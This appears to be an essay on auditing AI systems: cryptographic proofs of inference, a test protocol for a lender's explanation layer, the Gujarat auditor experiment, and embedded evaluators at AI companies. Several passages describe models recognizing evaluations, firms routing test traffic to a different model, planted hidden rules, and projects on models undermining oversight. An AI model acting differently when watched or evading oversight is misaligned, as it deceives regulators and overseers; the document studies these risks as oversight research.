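
Researchers can now produce proofs for the outputs of much larger models than before, but not for the models' explanations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system and compares it with FlashProve.

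| System | Largest model tested | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | Under 1,000 weights | Up to 1.5 minutes | 13 KB | The bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 word-pieces | 141 MB | A whole reply came from the committed model |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, 16 billion used per word-piece | About 9 seconds per 1,024 word-pieces, in batches | 19 MB | By default, one word-piece of the reply |

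These proofs take a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable also doesn't keep the weights secret, and after about 20,000 proofs, enough of them would have leaked to matter to a company with a private model.

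Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. With Sable, the whole-number version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next word-piece only 86.3% of the time, although whole-number versions of other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Song proposes checking ordinary arithmetic by sampling parts of the computation, but at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong every time and still pass.

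A regulator can reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a few decisions, choosing them after the lender has committed to a model and made its decisions. If proving a decision costs 95 times as much as making it, proving one in 1,000 would add about 10% to the lender's computing bill. If the lender had used another model for 1% of its decisions, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those decisions.

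*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a financial institution proving that its credit scores come from an approved model. Even if the proof is perfect, the auditor still has to check where the approved input data came from and whether the institution proved the statement the regulator cares about.

### Fresh cases from real use

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software could recognize the tests. The lender's network is unlikely to learn to recognize a test by itself, but the lender could send applications from the regulator's address to a different model. Recent language models show signs of recognizing evaluations on their own, so their test cases also have to look like ordinary requests.

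Tests should therefore be unannounced, and the cases should change each time so that the lender's engineers can't tune the layer to them. The tests should use real applications because invented ones may leave out the combinations on which the layer fails. In the salary example, an official who made up 1,000 typical applicants might not have put any of them in the areas with poor repayment records.

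The regulator can sample decisions the lender has already made instead of sending fake customers, as long as the lender committed to the model beforehand and can't alter the records. The lender then can't behave differently for the test, because when it made each decision it didn't know which ones the regulator would choose.

### A protocol for a rule

A regulator could combine these tests as follows. The numbers are only starting points.

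1. Before each version goes into use, the lender files a signed hash of the weights, the interpretability layer, the code that prepares applications and the code that draws the screen.
2. The lender stores every application with its score, its explanation and the hash of the version that produced them. It sends the applicant a copy of the explanation, so that it can't quietly rewrite the record.
3. Without notice, the regulator randomly draws 300 stored applications from each group that matters, including refused applicants and those near the cut-off.
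4. A tester reruns them on a copy with the right hash and checks that the scores and explanations match the records. If the network is small enough, the lender also supplies cryptographic proofs for some of them.
5. The tester computes every score the lender advertises for a control layer trained on shuffled labels, and reports the margin between the two.
6. The tester writes down what each explanation predicts, changes the application and reruns the network. Some changes involve factors on the screen and others involve factors that it leaves out. The rule fixes the tolerance in advance and limits the share of failures in each group.
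7. Someone outside the lender's engineering team trains copies with planted rules, along with some clean copies. Inspectors examine them with and without the layer.
8. If the layer fails, the lender repairs it, and the tester repeats the process with new applications.

The seventh step, which uses planted rules, is the weakest. The first six deal with the lender's actual model and decisions, but this one deals with altered copies of the model, and in *AuditBench* a tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had altered the models. A lender could also choose a way of planting rules that suits its layer, so the regulator should specify several methods and keep the rules secret. The regulator has good reason to distrust a layer that misses a large, simple planted rule, but learns much less if the layer finds it, and shouldn't let that result make up for a failure in the intervention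 tests.

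## Who does the checking and how they are chosen and paid

The protocol for testing the lender's interpretability layer works only if the testers are willing to report failures. A tester whom the lender chooses and pays has a reason to find few problems. Even an honest tester may end up examining the lender's procedures instead of its network.

### Auditing the controls instead of the work

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, which grew faster than auditors' ability to meet them. Auditors can't watch everything a hospital or a bank does, so they moved towards checking the organization's own system for controlling its work, which is much easier to examine because it produces documents. Power calls this "the control of control". Organizations respond by making their performance auditable, with targets, records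 and sign-offs, and an audit can then go smoothly even when the work is going badly.

An auditor of this kind would ask whether the lender has a written policy on explanations, a committee that reviews them and a log of monthly tests. The lender could have all three, and the auditor could truthfully report this without testing whether changing a postcode changes the score.

Checking controls is useful because the lender retrains every month, so good internal tests will catch more drift than one outside visit a year. But unless the auditor repeats some of those tests on the network, the audit relies on the lender's word that they work. Power's book interprets how auditing developed, mainly in Britain, and doesn't measure how many audits are empty.

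### The Gujarat experiment

The best measurement of what happens when a firm picks and pays its auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme made highly polluting plants hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

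Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to end the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up, but lost.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 to new rules for two years, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

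1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

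For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the results for each auditor. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

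| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. The last row compares auditors' readings with the repeat readings across all pollutants. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules.

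Many of the honest reports came from firms that had been filing false ones, so Gujarat didn't need to find better auditors to improve its audits. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely high readings under the old rules, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard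 deviations.

The experiment tested the four parts as one package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. That suggests the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on what the auditor measures. A regulator could keep a list of approved testers, pick one at random for each lender and pay the testers from a levy on all lenders. This requires a reasonable number of both testers and companies to test. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. It would therefore suit several hundred lenders much better than the few companies that build the most advanced models, because only a handful of organizations know how to evaluate those models.

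Repeat checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one way, because a second tester could rerun the same version of the lender's network on the same applications. The typical repeat reading in Gujarat came ten days after the audit, when the plant might have been running differently.

Deciding what the two testers should measure is harder. In Gujarat, everyone agreed on what 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre meant, and the auditors and colleges used the same technology and procedures. Two honest testers of an interpretability layer might choose different salary changes or different tolerances. Written reasoning is even harder to judge consistently, since the results of Young's hint experiments depended heavily on the choice of judge. If pay depended on agreement with the second tester, the first would learn to copy that tester's method, including its mistakes. The rule would have to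 specify the method before it made sense to pay testers for accuracy.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by planting faults for inspectors to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it, but they used repeat readings instead because pollution varies by itself. An AI regulator could base part of testers' pay on how many copies they classify correctly in the protocol's planted-rule test. The regulator would know the right answers, so the test wouldn't require an agreed general measure of faithfulness.

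The Gujarat results also depended on a regulator that acted. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. Similarly, a truthful report about the lender's layer will change little if the lender expects the regulator to ignore it.

### When a firm gains from being hard to explain

Better audits can backfire if violations are easier to prove when an AI model is easy to explain. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) derives this result in an economic model of a firm and a regulator.

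The firm uses an algorithm that might break the rules without the firm's knowledge. It chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, *x*, and how hard to work on compliance, which sets the probability *p* that the algorithm behaves properly. The regulator chooses *m*, the probability of an audit. If the algorithm misbehaves, an audit detects this with probability η(*x*), and the firm pays a fine *F*. The firm minimizes

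C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

C is the cost of moving explainability away from *x*₀, the level the firm would choose if nobody regulated it. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own faults more cheaply. The last term is the expected fine. The regulator minimizes the expected harm that escapes detection plus the cost of auditing:

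(1 − m · η(x)) · (1 − p) · K + γ(m)

where K is the harm from misconduct and γ(*m*) is what the audits cost.

If the regulator can't see *x* before deciding whom to audit, the firm goes above *x*₀ only when the saving on compliance is larger than the increase in the expected fine. In symbols, with Ψₓ as the change in compliance cost and η′ as the change in detection for a small rise in explainability,

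−Ψₓ > η′(x) · (1 − p) · m · F

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lender's network breaks the law, the regulator audits half of all lenders, and the fine is £10 million. A faithful layer would save the lender £200,000 on internal checks but raise an audit's chance of detecting a violation from 30% to 60%. The expected fine would rise from £300,000 to £600,000, so the lender is better off without the layer even if it is free. If the layer raised detection only to 40%, the expected fine would rise by £100,000, and the lender would pay up to £100,000 for the layer.

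Lambin and Raizonville find that audits always encourage explainability if they work equally well on clear and opaque algorithms. If audits work much better on clear ones, the firm may deliberately go below *x*₀, which they call obfuscation. A larger fine can make this worse. In the example, doubling the fine doubles the extra risk from the faithful layer, although it also gives the lender more reason to comply. In such cases, Lambin and Raizonville suggest either leaving firms alone or setting a minimum standard of explainability, which firms would meet but not exceed.

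Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are can also either strengthen or weaken their incentive to invest in explainability. A firm that understands its algorithm is more likely to comply, so the regulator may audit it less, which rewards the investment. But the regulator may instead focus on firms with explainable algorithms because audits of those firms are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism and propose that regulators credibly commit to avoiding it. They also note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to make their algorithms explainable if they had to prove their innocence than if the regulator had to prove their guilt.

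The model uses no data from real firms. It also assumes that a regulator who can observe explainability observes it correctly, which is not true when a ceremonial layer is present. If the regulator audits lenders less when their explanations look good, the lender's two bars would reduce the scrutiny it faces without making its network any easier to understand.

Still, the model gives a good reason to prefer tests that don't depend on the firm's layer. If a tester can change the postcode and rerun the network, an opaque design protects the lender less, so the lender has much less reason to choose one. The model also helps explain why a minimum standard isn't enough on its own. Lambin and Raizonville acknowledge that such a standard requires a precise measure of explainability.

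### What the EU and California can check

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies such as OpenAI that develop general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). These powers don't cover the lender's credit-scoring network, which falls under the separate rules for high-risk systems.

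The AI Office has the independence that Gujarat's auditors lacked, because the companies can't choose, pay or dismiss it. But it has less control over the standard. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must disclose information at set stages of development, but Martino Lena points out that they largely decide what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a request in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but a company that counted refusals as failures would get a different figure from the same behaviour.

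Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers must make such judgements. Developers would explain their choice at each point, so the office could compare companies. The list would make it easier to see why two results differ, though it wouldn't create the agreed measurement that Gujarat had. The office could also use its power to run evaluations to repeat a random sample of the companies' own tests, much as Gujarat did with the engineering colleges. The AI Act doesn't require it to repeat a fixed share.

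California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, starts with what companies report about themselves. As the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The law takes this approach because companies have much of the expertise and the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

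This comes close to what Power describes, since the law deals mainly with a company's account of its own controls. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a first step and concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the state will have to take much of what companies report on trust.

The report's own contributors show how few people do this work. Since contributing, one writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, another to Anthropic, and one of the advisers to OpenAI. A third writer works for Transluce, a research organization that is now one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. These ties are not evidence of bias, but a regulator that drew evaluators at random from such a small community would often have to draw again because of a conflict of interest.

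### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, and models can recognize tests. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from such work, but its argument also applies to the lender, because an outsider who sees only this month's network can't tell whether the engineers rejected a more faithful version last month.

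In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators this kind of access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October, from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

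METR had already shown that reviewers can learn more with private access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

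Nothing in the public version was false, but a reader without the private version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. METR corrected that impression, but readers still have to trust METR about the evidence. To make that easier, METR lists the private material it used in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report. The list includes five passages missing from that report's public version, and METR tries to mark the conclusions that rely on private material.

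*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has a small staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

The objection is right that METR has no authority to stop a release or punish anyone. But METR's work still counts as a check if that includes telling the public something the company had left vague. The evidence from the Gujarat auditors also suggests that the terms of the job can matter more than who does it. On that evidence, the most worrying part of the arrangement is that Anthropic chose its evaluator and can end the relationship, though under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't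 hold equity in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

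Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce wants to find out how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception, which goes further than confirming that OpenAI runs them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. The team will also study whether reasoning about such attempts would be detectable, which makes the project an outside check on the chain of thought as a safeguard.

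Apollo Research also negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Any mandate could easily copy this term. If the lender let a tester see only approved applications, the tester could at least tell the public that nobody had tested the refusals.

The table compares these arrangements with the new rules in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | What the firm can restrict | Independent repeat of results |
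|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | Neither the choice of auditor nor the fee | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| EU AI Office | The Commission | Little, unless a court agrees | Possible, but no fixed share |
| California's SB 53 | The state, plus any evaluator the company hires | Parts of what it publishes | Possible, but no fixed share |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Some findings, through redaction, and access itself | None announced |
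| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | Scope, confidential details and timing | None announced |

None of the four AI arrangements is known to link an evaluator's pay to accuracy. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeat checks would also help with this concern. If METR and Apollo Research ran the same test at the same company without seeing each other's results, a disagreement would show either that one had made a mistake or that the test was too vague.

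### Secrets, security and small developers

Companies have real reasons to limit what evaluators publish. Anthropic explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A report that describes exactly how to get past a model's safeguards could do more harm than the weakness it exposes. The lender has a similar but milder commercial concern, since publishing its model's weights would give competitors its main asset.

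These reasons justify keeping some findings from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as to the plant. An AI law could likewise require evaluators to send the full report to the regulator and publish a redacted version. California's law has part of this arrangement, in that companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. The lender could still hide the contribution of postcode by calling it a trade secret, so someone else has to decide whether each redaction is necessary.

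Honest checking also costs money. The central fund in Gujarat paid almost twice the usual price of an audit, because the usual price didn't cover the work. Six evaluators working for four months is two years of skilled labour. A company like OpenAI would hardly notice that expense, but a small lender couldn't afford it. A £100,000 test adds 10 pence per application for a lender that handles a million applications a year, and £100 per application for one that handles a thousand.

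California limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That limit makes sense for catastrophic risks, which come mostly from the largest models, but it works less well for credit, because an applicant refused by a small lender needs a true reason just as much as one refused by a large lender. A levy based on the number of applications would spread the cost more fairly, and the regulator could select small lenders for testing less often without exempting them. Lenders that buy the same model from one supplier could also share a test, as long as none of them retrains the model afterwards.
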